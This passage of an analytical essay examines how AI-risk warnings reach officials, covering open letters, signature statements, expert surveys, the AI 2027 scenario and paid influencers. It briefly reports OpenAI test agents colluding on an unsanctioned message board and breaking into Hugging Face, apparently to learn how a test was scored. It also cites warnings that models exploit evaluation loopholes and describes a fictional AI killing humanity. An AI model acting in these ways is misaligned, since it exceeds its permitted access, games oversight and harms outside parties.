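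In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute explained that its staff wrote the letter after consulting AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize), and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. The other signers learned of the letter only when they were asked to sign it. But Fortune (2023) opened its story with Musk and Wozniak, Apple's co-founder. Musk had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, earlier that month. A pause at the level of GPT-4 would have held back OpenAI immediately, but xAI only once it caught up.

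The list of names was also unreliable at first. Someone shared the letter before its release date, and pranksters added people who had never signed. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had to deny signing it. Some real signers qualified their support when reporters contacted them, and the organizers replied that they hadn't expected everyone to agree with every word.

No government imposed a moratorium. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that the British government published a paper on AI the day the letter made the news, promising to avoid "heavy-handed legislation," and that European legislators were already negotiating the EU AI Act. The organizers' best example of the letter's influence was UNESCO, the United Nations' culture and science agency, which they said had used it to press countries to adopt the agency's existing principles on AI ethics.

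### One sentence about extinction

Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, avoided most of these problems by asking for much less. Its *Statement on AI Risk* is 22 words long: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The statement did not estimate the risk or propose a remedy. The organizers wanted to make the subject easier to raise and to show people who worried about it how many others did too. They confirmed each signature by email or in person.

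The Center for AI Safety, which organized the statement, made a stronger claim when announcing it. The headline of its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put the risk of extinction "on Scale with Nuclear War." The signers had listed AI with nuclear war as a priority, without saying whether the two dangers were similar in size.

The press release named scientists first, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with him, but the German broadcaster DW headlined its 2023 story *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*. The signers also included a congressman, a climate activist, a constitutional lawyer and professors who study pandemics. When the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted the sentence that October, he attributed it to "hundreds of the world's leading AI experts."

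Officials took up this warning faster than the first. Von der Leyen (2023), the president of the European Commission, quoted it in full to the European Parliament in September and called for a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, told people not to lose sleep over extinction and said some experts thought it would never happen. He announced an AI Safety Institute to test models, proposed an international expert panel, and said he would not rush to regulate.

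Sunak said that leaders had to act when "so many of the biggest developers" were themselves warning of the danger. This is unusually direct evidence that the signers' identity mattered to an official. He also cited an assessment by British intelligence agencies, so the statement was not his only reason. The 22-word statement did not include a proposal for a testing institute or an expert panel, and its vagueness probably helped, because a politician could endorse it and then choose the policy.

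### A prohibition on superintelligence

The third text, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, made a much larger demand. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in." It defines superintelligence as AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The announcement, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, defines it as outperforming all humans at *most* cognitive tasks. Developers would reach that threshold sooner, so a legislator drafting the ban would have to choose between the two definitions.

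Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed again, joined by a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders, a papal adviser on AI and the musician will.i.am. The list showed, as the organizers intended, that opposition crossed political lines. It also gave editors celebrities to feature. *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (O'Brien, 2025), an Associated Press story carried by Fortune, began with the duke and duchess, and its headline described a call for a ban on superintelligence "before it destroys the world." Russell, by contrast, described the proposal as a requirement for adequate safety measures, not a ban in the usual sense.

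The institute published a poll with the statement. Sixty-four percent of Americans thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it was safe, and 5 percent supported the existing lack of regulation. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told reporters that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence." He seems to have subtracted 5 from 100, which counts people who were unsure, or who wanted some regulation but no ban, as opponents of the race. The 64 percent figure supported his case better and was already a large majority.

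The statement gathered more than 134,000 signatures, but no government has prohibited superintelligence. At the United Nations in September 2026, some world leaders called for reining in the race to build it. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026), the institute's executive director, welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but wanted practical solutions. A few days later, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence," according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). If American officials now use the new term for any AI system, it will be harder to explain to them that the proposed prohibition was never meant to cover chatbots.

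### What a signature shows

A signature on the May 2023 statement reveals little about how likely the signer thinks extinction is. Someone who put the chance at one in two could reasonably sign, and so could someone who put it at one in a thousand, since that still amounts to eight million expected deaths in a population of eight billion. The signatures also don't show what share of readers were willing to sign, because nobody counts those who declined.

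Much of the signers' expertise is in building AI. Engineers who design a model know a lot about what it can do now, but whether its successors will escape human control also depends on how companies and governments behave, and on systems that nobody has built. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that compared specialists with "superforecasters," people with excellent records of forecasting ordinary political and economic events. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent.

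The tournament's questions about AI progress give reason to doubt that the forecasters are right about extinction and the specialists are alarmists. On average, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6 percent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups were badly wrong, though the specialists were closer. A good record of forecasting elections may not carry over to a technology that changes this fast, and nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction.

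### Who gains from the warning

Some critics think the warnings serve the companies that join in them, because telling the public that a product could end civilization also implies that it is extraordinarily powerful. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, argued in October 2023 that large technology companies were exaggerating the risk of extinction to get rules that would burden their open-source competitors. By September 2026 the suspicion had reached the White House. After Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned of catastrophe unless the AI race slowed down, Trump attacked him and other executives who wanted regulation. The headline of Edelson (2026), in *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions*, included the phrase "a sick conspiracy".

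Ng's argument doesn't fit many of the signers. Hinton left Google in May 2023 so he could speak freely, and most of the professors had no AI company to protect. It also doesn't fit every executive. Sam Altman wrote in early 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. OpenAI and Google also opposed California's SB 1047, which would be odd if they had raised the alarm in order to get regulated.

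A weaker version of the criticism, that the signatures are poor evidence of sincerity, holds up better. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind head the three leading developers. They signed the 22-word statement, which required nothing of them, but did not sign either of the two texts that would have stopped their work. Signing the statement was no harder for an insincere executive than for a sincere one, so it fails Spence's condition for a credible signal. All three may well have meant what they signed. A self-serving warning can still be true, and officials make the same mistake whether they dismiss it because of who gains from it or believe it because of who signed.

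### Two surveys, two kinds of expert

A survey improves on a petition because it records disagreement, but its results depend heavily on whom the researchers count as experts.

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and got 111 responses. Two thirds of respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were safety researchers, most of whom came from the fellowship that funded the study. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 percent thought people generally overstated those risks.

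Field also asked respondents how well they knew some basic AI safety concepts, including instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would find it useful to protect itself and gain resources. Sixty-three percent had never heard of it or knew only the name, 16 percent knew a little, and 21 percent knew it well or fairly well. Field's summary overstates this unfamiliarity by reporting that only 21 percent "had heard of" the concept. Field also asked about scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Among respondents who knew of scalable oversight, 15 percent agreed that people can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

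From this Field suggests that some of the skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. It may, but the evidence is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so knowledge accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that opinion. The safety researchers, about ten people, could have produced most of it. On a five-point scale, their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57, and everyone else's was about 3.3. Suppose they also rated their knowledge of the concept 2 points higher than the others did, and that the ratings had a standard deviation of 1.3 (both figures are guesses). Then the correlation would be about

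0.093 × 0.907 × 2 × (−1.72) / (1.3 × 1.19) ≈ −0.19

even if knowledge and opinion had nothing to do with each other among the other hundred respondents.

People who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. Field's survey included a small test of whether reading changes minds. Respondents each read one of four short texts, including a passage by Russell and a magazine article that didn't mention extinction, then answered the questions again. Their views moved slightly toward concern, but the shift was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people remained by that stage, about 22 per text, so the test could have detected only a large effect.

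Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) chose their experts quite differently for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They ran a Delphi study, in which researchers put the same questions to a panel several times and show the members each other's anonymous answers between rounds. The 272 participants needed at least two years in a relevant job, such as one at an AI laboratory or a safety organization, or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Many of them therefore work on AI risks for a living. The researchers invited 826 people directly or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 of these completed the survey. The other 109 or so apparently came through a public self-nomination form or professional networks.

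For each kind of risk they claimed to know about, participants divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. If organizations and governments took no new precautions, the panel gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe by 2030. Dangerous capabilities in AI systems had the highest estimate, 21.5 percent, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21 percent. AI that pursues unintended goals, the danger closest to the extinction warnings, got about 17 percent, or 9 percent if organizations and governments took practical, affordable precautions.

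These numbers are alarming, but they aren't estimates of extinction risk. Saeri and colleagues defined a catastrophe as either more than a million deaths or a financial loss above $100 billion, which is less than a thousandth of the world's yearly output. A severe cyberattack could cause a loss that large without threatening anyone's survival. A minister who heard that experts see a 10 percent chance of AI catastrophe would probably not have such a loss in mind. The researchers acknowledge that their participants are risk specialists without forecasting records, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than superforecasters do.

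Machine learning researchers are also biased, since their careers depend on AI's growth and they can easily work for years without reading about its long-term dangers. A panel that mixed the two groups would not be neutral either, because its answer would depend on the proportion of each. Officials can at least ask who was invited to take a survey. The actual panel's bias probably matters less for its main practical conclusion. The panel assigned most of the responsibility for reducing the risks to general-purpose AI developers and governments, and judged users and the public most vulnerable to them.

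### Whether extinction talk crowds out present harms

The pause letter's first footnote cites a 2021 paper on the dangers of language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, who publicly objected to the letter within days. They argued that the real harms of AI, such as exploited workers and systems that reproduce discrimination, come from what companies do now, and that talk of powerful digital minds distracts from those harms. The letter's organizers replied that they cared about both kinds of harm and had supported rules on both.

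Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim that warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from present harms in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments, they randomly assigned 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe without reducing their worry about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Every group worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

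This is good evidence against the claim that the public has a fixed capacity for worry. It is weaker evidence about governments, whose money, staff and legislative time are limited. Participants also read a few headlines once, whereas a minister may hear the same warning for years.

In Britain, present harms dropped off the official agenda. Sunak promised in 2023 that the new AI Safety Institute would study everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks. In February 2025 the new government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias. Warnings about extinction were probably a small part of the reason, because the new government wanted to concentrate on crime and national security, and the American government had by then turned against the language of AI safety. Vice President Kamala Harris spoke at the 2023 summit of threats both to humanity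 as a whole and to individuals, while J.D. Vance told the 2025 summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety (Bommasani, 2025, *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*).

### The break-in and the resignations of 2026

Two events in 2026 tested whether incidents influence people more than signed warnings do. In July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to find out how OpenAI scored the test. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot," and the Los Angeles Times reported that California sued the company over it in November.

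In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month reported a surge in public attention to AI risk. The Center campaigns on AI risk, but Edelson independently reported in mid-September that fear of AI had become a major issue in the American midterm elections. He attributed this to Amodei's warning. By the end of the month, Trump had met Amodei, Musk, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and other executives and announced a voluntary safety pact (TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026)).

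It's hard to say how much the resignation, Amodei's warning and the election campaign each contributed, because they all fell within a few weeks. Weekly counts of searches and news stories from June to October would show whether attention rose after the break-in, after METR's findings or only in September. If it rose only in September, a credentialed person's story drew more attention than an attack on a real company by 700 agents.

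Resigning is also more convincing than signing. A researcher who thought the danger was slight would have little reason to give up a well-paid job over it, so Coxon was probably sincere. But Coxon could still be wrong about the odds of extinction, which are as hard to judge from inside Anthropic as from outside. According to the same newsletter, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed there, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent but considered current models low-risk. In October, Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading companies. If many do, officials will hear more warnings from former employees, and the companies will have fewer employees who would notice a problem.

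### A report written by procedure

The expert panel that Sunak proposed in 2023 led to the International AI Safety Report. The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), appeared in February. More than 30 people wrote it, and outside specialists reviewed the early drafts. A panel with members nominated by more than 30 countries and international organizations then commented on the whole text, as did senior researchers, companies and civil society groups. The writers had the final say, and the report contains no policy recommendations. Its list of nominating governments includes China but not the United States.

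Bengio, who signed all three warnings, chairs the project, but the procedure makes him work with people who disagree with him. Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser and Sayash Kapoor was a writer, though both had criticized the pause letter for ignoring real risks in favor of science fiction. OpenAI, Meta and Deloitte were among the reviewers. The resulting report is much less dramatic than the warnings. Loss of control gets about 8 of the 52 pages on risks, in a chapter that also covers scams, cyberattacks, unreliable systems and jobs.

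Bengio and colleagues limited the second edition to risks that arise from the most capable systems, dropping the first edition's coverage of bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm. They did this to complement a new United Nations scientific panel that considers the broader concerns. Critics like Bender and Gebru could fairly say that present harms lost their place in an official document, regardless of what Hoes and Gilardi found about the public.

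A yearly report also goes out of date quickly. According to the February edition, AI agents could reliably complete coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. By December they were often finishing work that takes a day or more. The report's warnings held up better. Bengio and colleagues wrote that models were increasingly able to tell tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into another company, apparently to learn how to do well on a test. Officials who had read the report had reason to expect something like this, but the voluntary pact came only after the break-in and the September alarm.

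Bommasani, who was also one of the 2026 edition's writers, calls the report the best synthesis of evidence available for AI policy, but he distinguishes collecting evidence from establishing what scientists agree on. The IPCC does both. Its authors meet repeatedly to try to reach agreement, describe uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical probabilities, and record dissent. He wants NeurIPS to organize something similar for AI because it draws more researchers than any rival conference, though he acknowledges that AI companies fund much of it. Field's survey suggests another difficulty, because its respondents were largely NeurIPS authors and most of them barely knew the concepts they would have to debate.

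The prohibition proposed in the 2025 statement would end once there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be built safely. Bommasani found no established process for forming a scientific consensus on AI policy, and he was unsure what the new United Nations panel would do. A government that adopted the prohibition would have to decide who could declare that scientists had reached a consensus.

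## Influencers, online video and the AI 2027 scenario

Few managers or ministers read an open letter or a scientific panel's report from start to finish. Most see a post, clip or headline about it, so the people who choose those posts have some influence over which claims about AI they hear. The best measurement of that influence concerns researchers and comes from a study of two X (formerly Twitter) accounts that post links to new AI papers.

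### What two popular accounts add to a paper

Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, studied papers that the influencers AK and Aran Komatsuzaki shared between December 2018 and October 2023. For each one, they looked for an unshared paper from the same year and the same conference or journal, with a similar number of authors who were about as prominent, judging by their citations and h-index (a researcher with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers cited at least 20 times each). Among the candidates, they picked the paper whose title and abstract were closest in topic. They found matches for 6,890 papers shared by AK and 955 shared by Komatsuzaki.

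Papers that AK shared had a median of 24 citations, compared with 14 for the matched papers. For Komatsuzaki, the medians were 31 and 12. The abstract describes the medians as "2-3 times higher," but the ratios are 1.7 and 2.6, and the lower ratio is for AK, who shared most of the papers.

The influencers may simply pick better papers. To test for this, Weissburg and colleagues compared the scores that conference reviewers had given to the papers in each pair, and found no significant difference. But they could find scores for only 939 of 7,222 pairs. They then asked whether the shared papers' advantage in citations was larger than any advantage in review scores. If *Y* is 1 for a paper whose citations exceed some cutoff, and *N* is 1 for a paper whose review score does, their estimate is

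effect = E[*Y* − *N* | shared] − E[*Y* − *N* | not shared].

For example, if shared papers were 19 percentage points more likely to be in the top half for citations and 5 points more likely to be in the top half for review scores, the estimated effect of sharing would be 14 points. The actual citation advantage before subtraction was 19 points for the top half, 16 for the top quarter and 9 for the top tenth. Subtracting the advantage in review scores reduced the estimates, but all of them stayed above zero.

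In relative terms, sharing seems to help highly cited papers most, although Weissburg and colleagues conclude that it helps less-cited papers most. If the cutoffs come from the two groups combined, a 9-point gap in the top tenth means that about 14.5 percent of shared papers and 5.5 percent of the others reached it, a ratio of 2.6. For the top half, the ratio is only about 1.5.

Reviewers also don't score everything that makes researchers cite a paper, such as a working demonstration or a famous laboratory. The matching ignored the authors' employers, although four of the five authors whom Komatsuzaki shared most often worked at Google or Microsoft. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences and identified each paper's funders from its acknowledgments. Between 2018 and 2022, 12 percent of the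 papers with industry funding were highly cited, compared with 4 percent of those with only other funding and 2 percent of those with none. Companies may choose the strongest researchers and give them more computing power, so the gap doesn't show that a company's money or name earns the citations. But an influencer who liked company papers would appear to raise citations even if nobody read the posts.

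Experiments would settle the question. Two earlier ones in other fields randomly chose which papers to promote on social media and found no effect on citations. Weissburg and colleagues reply that AI researchers use X more than most scientists do, and that these two accounts have far more followers than those in previous studies. That's plausible, and AK could test it by choosing at random which of each day's borderline papers to post. I suspect the posts cause some of the gap, but a citation shows only that another researcher noticed a paper, so it is weak evidence of what reaches managers and officials.

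### How AI 2027 spread

AI 2027, a scenario that the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in April 2025, was probably the most widely seen piece of writing about AI risk that year. It describes a fictional American company called OpenBrain that automates its own AI research during 2027, and whose systems soon become far more capable than people. Readers can choose between two endings. In one, the AI kills everyone by the middle of 2030 to make room for solar panels and data centers.

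The authors had unusually relevant credentials. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a 2021 forecast called "What 2026 Looks Like," then worked at OpenAI and left in a public dispute. Eli Lifland ranked first in a forecasting program run by RAND, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Scott Alexander, who writes that blog, turned the group's predictions into a story. He considers Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following years, though as a co-author he isn't a neutral judge. A high forecasting rank is better evidence of skill than a certificate with unlimited retakes, because a poor forecaster can't get the rank by paying to try again.

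*This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), a column published in The Star the same week as the scenario, called it "rigorously researched science fiction" and quoted Lifland saying that the group had tried to make its forecast engaging. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* reports that within weeks almost a million people had visited the website and 166,000 had watched an interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander. The authors spoke at Harvard and OpenAI, and their podcast hosts ranged from The New York Times to the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. In May the Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination" (Douthat, 2025, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*).

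Douthat's next guest was J.D. Vance, the American vice president, who told him in *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." Vance was a notable reader for the scenario to reach because he had told a summit three months earlier that he hadn't come to talk about AI safety.

Vance expected AI to change the economy relatively slowly, nearly the opposite of what the scenario predicts, but he worried that it might destroy cybersecurity. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI that seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause and Americans could end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI. Some people who worry about the risks described in AI 2027 thought the scenario had failed to persuade him, and others were pleased that a vice president would discuss a pause at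 all. Mowshowitz, in *AI #117*, took the second view and encouraged others to write essays, since officials evidently read them.

In July 80,000 Hours, the careers nonprofit, released a video about the scenario. By late December it had 8.9 million views and about 1.4 million hours of watch time, according to 80,000 Hours' *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (2025). Its makers had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views.

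### What the critics found

The neuroscientist Gary Marcus called AI 2027 a work of fiction and parts of it "mumbo jumbo." More useful objections concerned the forecasting models behind the scenario.

One of those models extrapolated how long a task AI could complete, measured by the time the task takes a person. It gave a lot of weight to the possibility that each doubling of this length would come faster than the last. Peter Johnson, an online commenter, pointed out that such a curve soon reaches enormous values from almost any starting point, even "a sloth with an abacus." Suppose the first doubling takes 5 months and every later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before. Then *n* doublings take

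5(1 − 0.9ⁿ)/(1 − 0.9) = 50(1 − 0.9ⁿ) months,

which never exceeds 50. Ten doublings take about 33 months. An AI that started out a thousand times worse would need ten more, but these would add only about 11 months. With a constant doubling time of 5 months, they would add 50.

The AI Futures Project conceded that it had built this curve in a "quick-and-dirty" way. It replied that the trend would not apply to a sloth, because the reasons to expect faster doublings hold only for systems that already have some general skills. It added that a second model had influenced its forecast more. This reply answers the joke better than the underlying objection, which is that much of the result came from the assumed shape of the curve, though readers might credit it to the data.

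Steve Newman, a software engineer, objected to the speed of the story after AI has automated research. The authors estimated that people working without such help would need about a hundred years to reach superintelligence, and they squeezed this into roughly one. Newman invoked Amdahl's law, which describes how the slowest part of a job limits the whole. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the total speeds up by

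1/[(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*].

If *s* is 250 and 5 percent of the work still goes at the old pace, the total speeds up by a factor of about 19 and the hundred years become more than five. If only 1 percent does, they become about a year and a half. The AI Futures Project endorsed a reply from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who argued that no work stays at the old pace once AI does every task better than the best researchers. He allowed that a shortage of computing power could still slow everything down. The disagreement is therefore about how much more a superhuman researcher could learn from the same number of experiments, which nobody could measure in 2025.

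Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) disclosed in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that they had found an error in their own widely shared graph, meaning its curve did not come from their model. AI's progress on coding tasks was keeping up with the corrected curve but was only 66 percent as fast as the original graph showed. Across all their numerical predictions for 2025, progress was at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. They had expected a score of 85 percent on a standard coding test by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5 percent. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded their forecast.

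### Why a scenario named for 2027 was not a forecast of 2027

Most of the coverage treated the title as a prediction. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. They chose 2027 because they thought it was the most likely single year. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 10 percent chance of arriving before 2027, 20 percent for 2027, 15 percent for 2028 and 12 percent for 2029, and spreads the rest thinly over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance of arrival by the end of that year is only 30 percent, and the median is 2029.

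A story about the most likely future also has to leave out interruptions that are individually unlikely. The AI Futures Project gave the example of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and mass unrest, each with a 30 percent chance of happening. If they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent.

The table shows how the two forecasters' median dates changed, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026).

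| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Reporters noticed the delay at the turn of the year. The Irish Examiner ran *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, almost the same headline as a story in The Guardian, and The Independent, the Daily Mirror and The Washington Post also covered the change. The AI Futures Project complained that several of these stories compared the old most likely year with a new median, and that they credited Kokotajlo with results that used Lifland's settings. The stories made the actual shift of two or three years look bigger. The project admitted that it hadn't reported its old medians very prominently.

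The forecast dates then moved earlier. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to the middle of 2028 (AI Futures Project, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). By August the AI Futures Project judged that AI was progressing 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down (2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

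The group's main evidence was an estimate by the evaluator METR, which had spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current extra speed. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast. Under the group's previous model, a speedup that large by November had less than a 4 percent chance, and the group could not say with confidence where the model had gone wrong.

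The 1.7 is uncertain. Under other assumptions about how hard the test questions were, METR's 1.9 ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. If the 80 percent stayed the same, the AI-driven speed would be anywhere from about 1.1 to 2.5 times the old one. METR also removed from the public version its evidence that computing power couldn't explain the change, so outsiders have to trust its judgment. Within two days the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *前OpenAI研究员改口*, reported the new forecast along with the range, the missing evidence and that the 80 percent was a guess. It handled the forecast more carefully than most outlets handled the MIT figure on failed pilots.

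### Whether the corrections traveled as far

Messinger and Floyd (2026) report in *New Video* that the video about AI 2027 had passed 10 million views by March 2026. More than a million of those views therefore came after late December, when Kokotajlo's median was about 2030. The AI 2027 team's blog post clarifying its dates had drawn 65 likes, though likes and views aren't comparable. The newspapers' "delay" stories must have reached many more people than the post did, but those stories themselves needed correcting.

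The dramatic claim spread further than its revision, which would usually count as a failure, but by November the original date looked better than the revised one. Someone who watched the video in 2025 and never heard about AI 2027 again would now roughly agree with its authors, though for reasons those authors had abandoned for a while.

### Famous forecasters and accurate ones

The psychologist Philip Tetlock's research gives a reason to distrust experts who appear on many podcasts. From the 1980s he asked people who commented on politics and economics for a living to put probabilities on future events, and in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) he analyzed more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 experts. Those the media sought out most were more overconfident than their lesser-known colleagues and tended to forecast less accurately. Tetlock's explanation was that journalists like people who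 apply one big idea to everything. Experts who often qualify their views make duller guests, but that habit was associated with better forecasts.

AI doesn't seem to fit this pattern so far. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, followed by AI experts. The leaders of AI companies, whom journalists often quote, were only a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that what they predicted for the next six months tended to happen in six to 18 months.

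Todd helped found 80,000 Hours, which made the video, and had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, so the result favors his own view, though he counts himself among those whose forecasts were too slow. The short test period is a bigger weakness. Anyone who always predicts faster progress will look accurate over 18 months in which progress speeds up, whereas Tetlock tracked his experts' forecasts for about two decades.

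The AI Futures Project has at least risked embarrassment by publishing numbers that others could check, grading them and offering bets to skeptics. One skeptic will pay the group $100 if AI reaches its "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028, and will collect $100 if it doesn't. Tetlock is on the list of possible judges for another bet. The stakes are too small to prove the group's sincerity, but pundits who never give dates can't be held to such bets at all.

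### What a minute of attention costs

The video about AI 2027 cost about $50,000 plus some 450 hours of staff time. 80,000 Hours calculates that this comes to $0.11 per hour watched. Its second video, about a chatbot that had called itself "MechaHitler," cost $0.39 per hour watched.

These are the costs of two hits. If the first video had got 50,000 views, the top of the range its makers expected, with the same average watch time, each hour watched would have cost about $20. Mox advertised a paid three-month fellowship for 20 makers of AI safety videos and calls the opportunity "attention arbitrage." It uses a more typical figure of 120 minutes watched per dollar, or about 0.8 cents a minute.

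Funders know that some minutes of viewing are more valuable than others. *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, from Manifund, a platform that funds charitable projects, multiplies viewing time by scores for the quality of the audience, the fidelity of the message and its alignment, apparently with what the evaluators want people to learn. The scores are judgments, and none of them measures whether viewers did anything afterward. A charity that wants better AI policy has no measure of results as convenient as the sales figures an advertiser can compare with its spending.

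The industry has far more money to spend. In spring 2026, a political committee funded by co-founders of Palantir and OpenAI was spending millions to defeat Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, according to The Ezra Klein Show (2026). Payments from such committees to influencers are much harder to trace. American consumer regulators act against unlabeled advertising for products, but political posts fall under election law, which has a loophole that both parties use to pay online commentators (Tani, 2026, *Senate Democrat's new bills would restrict AI-powered ads and paid influencers*). Because California has stricter rules, the public learned that the billionaire Tom Steyer's campaign for governor had paid some influencers hundreds of thousands of dollars.

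In July 2026 Senator Adam Schiff of California announced the Promoting Authenticity with Influencer Disclaimers Act, or PAID Act, which would require influencers to disclose in some videos and audio posts that a political committee paid for them. Sheldon Whitehouse, another Democratic senator, has a similar bill. Schiff's bill would cover a committee that paid a YouTuber to attack Bores. As Tani describes it, the bill would not cover a charity that pays for a video about extinction or a company that pays someone to praise AI in general, unless the money went through a political committee.

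### Evangelists on the payroll

Some companies employ their own AI influencers. Bloomberg Government's *Hands-on AI Corporate Evangelists Surface as Hot Commodity* (2026) describes a growing number of jobs with "evangelist" in the title at companies such as Adobe, Salesforce and Databricks. Anthropic advertised for one to work with start-ups. Some evangelists promote a vendor's products to customers, and others persuade their own colleagues to use AI. Evangelists are supposed to emphasize AI's potential more than its dangers, so a manager who gets most of her information from them will hear little about safety.

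Zack Kass, a consultant and well-known speaker who used to run OpenAI's commercial team, told Bloomberg Government that there is a lot of money in working out whom a new market should listen to. Rachel Dzombak, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, said that the barrier to calling yourself an AI expert is "functionally zero." This is Spence's worst case, in which a fraud can claim the title as easily as a specialist. Dzombak teaches a course meant to give evangelists more depth, so she benefits from the complaint, but it's hard to disagree with her. Kass suggests preferring people who do things with the technology over those who only talk about it. He also distrusts anyone whose posts appear at 6 a.m. every day and read as though AI wrote them.

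A good evangelist can still be useful, because someone who uses AI agents every day will know about failures that a compliance officer has only read about. Colleagues may also tell her about mistakes they would hide from an auditor. Whether she reports any of this depends on whether her employer judges her by how many people adopt the tools.

### Whether anyone acts on what they see

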